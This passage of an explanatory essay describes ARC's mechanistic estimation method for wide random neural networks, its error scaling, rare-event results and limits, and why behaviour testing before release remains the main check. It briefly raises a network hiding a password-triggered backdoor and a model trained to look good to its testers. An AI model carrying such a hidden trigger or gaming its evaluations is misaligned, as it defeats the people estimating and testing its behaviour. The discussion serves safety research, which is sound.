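This procedure goes through every layer of the network once, in order, but carries a summary of all inputs instead of a single input. It resembles a coarse-graining because it discards most of the detail about individual inputs and gives an approximate rule for how the summary changes from one layer to the next.

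Keeping more orders of cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation. A network with n units in each layer has n³ third-order cumulants, or about 17 million for n = 256. Wu and colleagues found a compressed way of storing them that reduces the computation by a factor of about n. They also had to take special care with cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once. When they left this refinement out, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

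They prove that, with the refinement, the algorithm's average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width of the network, if the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K. For a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε², while the best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. The proof assumes that each unit applies a polynomial to its input, and that ε² is at most about 1/n² but no smaller than some fixed power of 1/n.

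Constant factors could cancel the theoretical gain at realistic sizes, so Wu and colleagues also tested the algorithm on ReLU networks up to 256 units wide. They compared its estimates with averages over some 17 billion samples. On networks of width 256 with four hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that in some of these tests, the algorithm matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. Sampling with evenly spread inputs improved on plain sampling by at most a factor of ten.

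The advantage was greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLUs with units that output 1 if their input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. Their algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. For events 100 times rarer than 1 in 5,695, or roughly two in a million, its typical error was under 30% of the true probability. A sample of 5,695 runs would nearly always contain no such event, giving an estimate of zero. About one time in a hundred it would contain one, giving an estimate 100 times too high. The algorithm outperformed all the other methods until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1 in 5,695.

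### The limits of the result

The algorithm gets worse as networks get deeper. At width 256, its squared error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower for networks with four. With eight, it did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. If so, going from two hidden layers to eight makes the error 64 times larger when K is 3. A wider network would restore the algorithm's advantage, but nobody knows how to match sampling for networks that are very deep compared with their width, or for narrow networks when people want very high accuracy.

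Counting operations also makes the method look faster than it is. ARC reports that its programs often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimized them for the hardware. Wu and colleagues expect further programming work to solve this.

The most serious limit is that the weights have to be random, whereas the networks people deploy have been trained. Training selects weights that work together, so some high-order cumulants that are negligible in a random network can become important, and an algorithm that drops them will then be inaccurate. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. The training worked, but slightly less efficiently than the ordinary method, perhaps because the estimates became less reliable as the weights moved away from their random starting values.

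The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to extend the method by giving the algorithm advice about which high-order cumulants matter, and updating the advice after each training step. ARC compares this to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and the update as the inductive step. It has also made progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the layer after it is trained. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview by one of its researchers, says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem that involves finding structure and turning it into advice. The overview adds that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

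Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its text than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them would reveal no more than running the network. ARC proposes to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it forms, before anything can hide it. This would require cooperation from whoever trains the network, and would not help someone who has only the finished weights.

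*One-way functions*, which are easy to compute but very hard to reverse, cause a related difficulty. ARC has suggested describing trained weights as a typical random draw from some simpler, structured distribution, but acknowledges that this does not quite work. A network might begin by computing a one-way function of its own weights, and the structure that matters could then be in the result, while the weights themselves looked random.

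An estimate of how often a network will misbehave on random inputs may not hold for inputs chosen by an attacker. For example, a network could apply a one-way function to a 128-bit password in its input, compare the result with a stored value, and misbehave only if they match. Someone who found this check in the weights could not recover the password, but she could work out that a random password would match with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. That estimate would be right for random inputs but far too low for inputs from an attacker who knew the password.

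Estimates for real models therefore need a description of the inputs those models will receive, and nobody can deduce from the weights how often people ask for help with homework. ARC accepts that this description has to come from observation. It argues that relying on observation is safe here because, although training might have shaped a model to look good to its testers, nothing has shaped the questions people ask in that way. The password case is an exception, since an attacker chooses questions to cause harm. ARC says it has spent very little time on real-world inputs so far.

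### Learning by testing

For now, developers learn most of what they know about a model's behaviour by running it. If a new model does not reliably stay within the limits they have set for it in internal tests, they can decide not to release it without a theory of why it behaves this way or a proof that it would do so again.

Tests of this kind are a form of prediction because they take place before the public uses the model. They are like running a Life pattern on a fast machine to forecast its run on a slower one, except that the external conditions are never quite the same in the second run. An agent in a test deals with simulated websites and users, and real ones will respond differently. Testers also see only a small sample of what can happen. They have a good chance of finding a fault that appears in one task out of a hundred, but users will probably be the first to encounter one that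 appears in one out of a hundred million.
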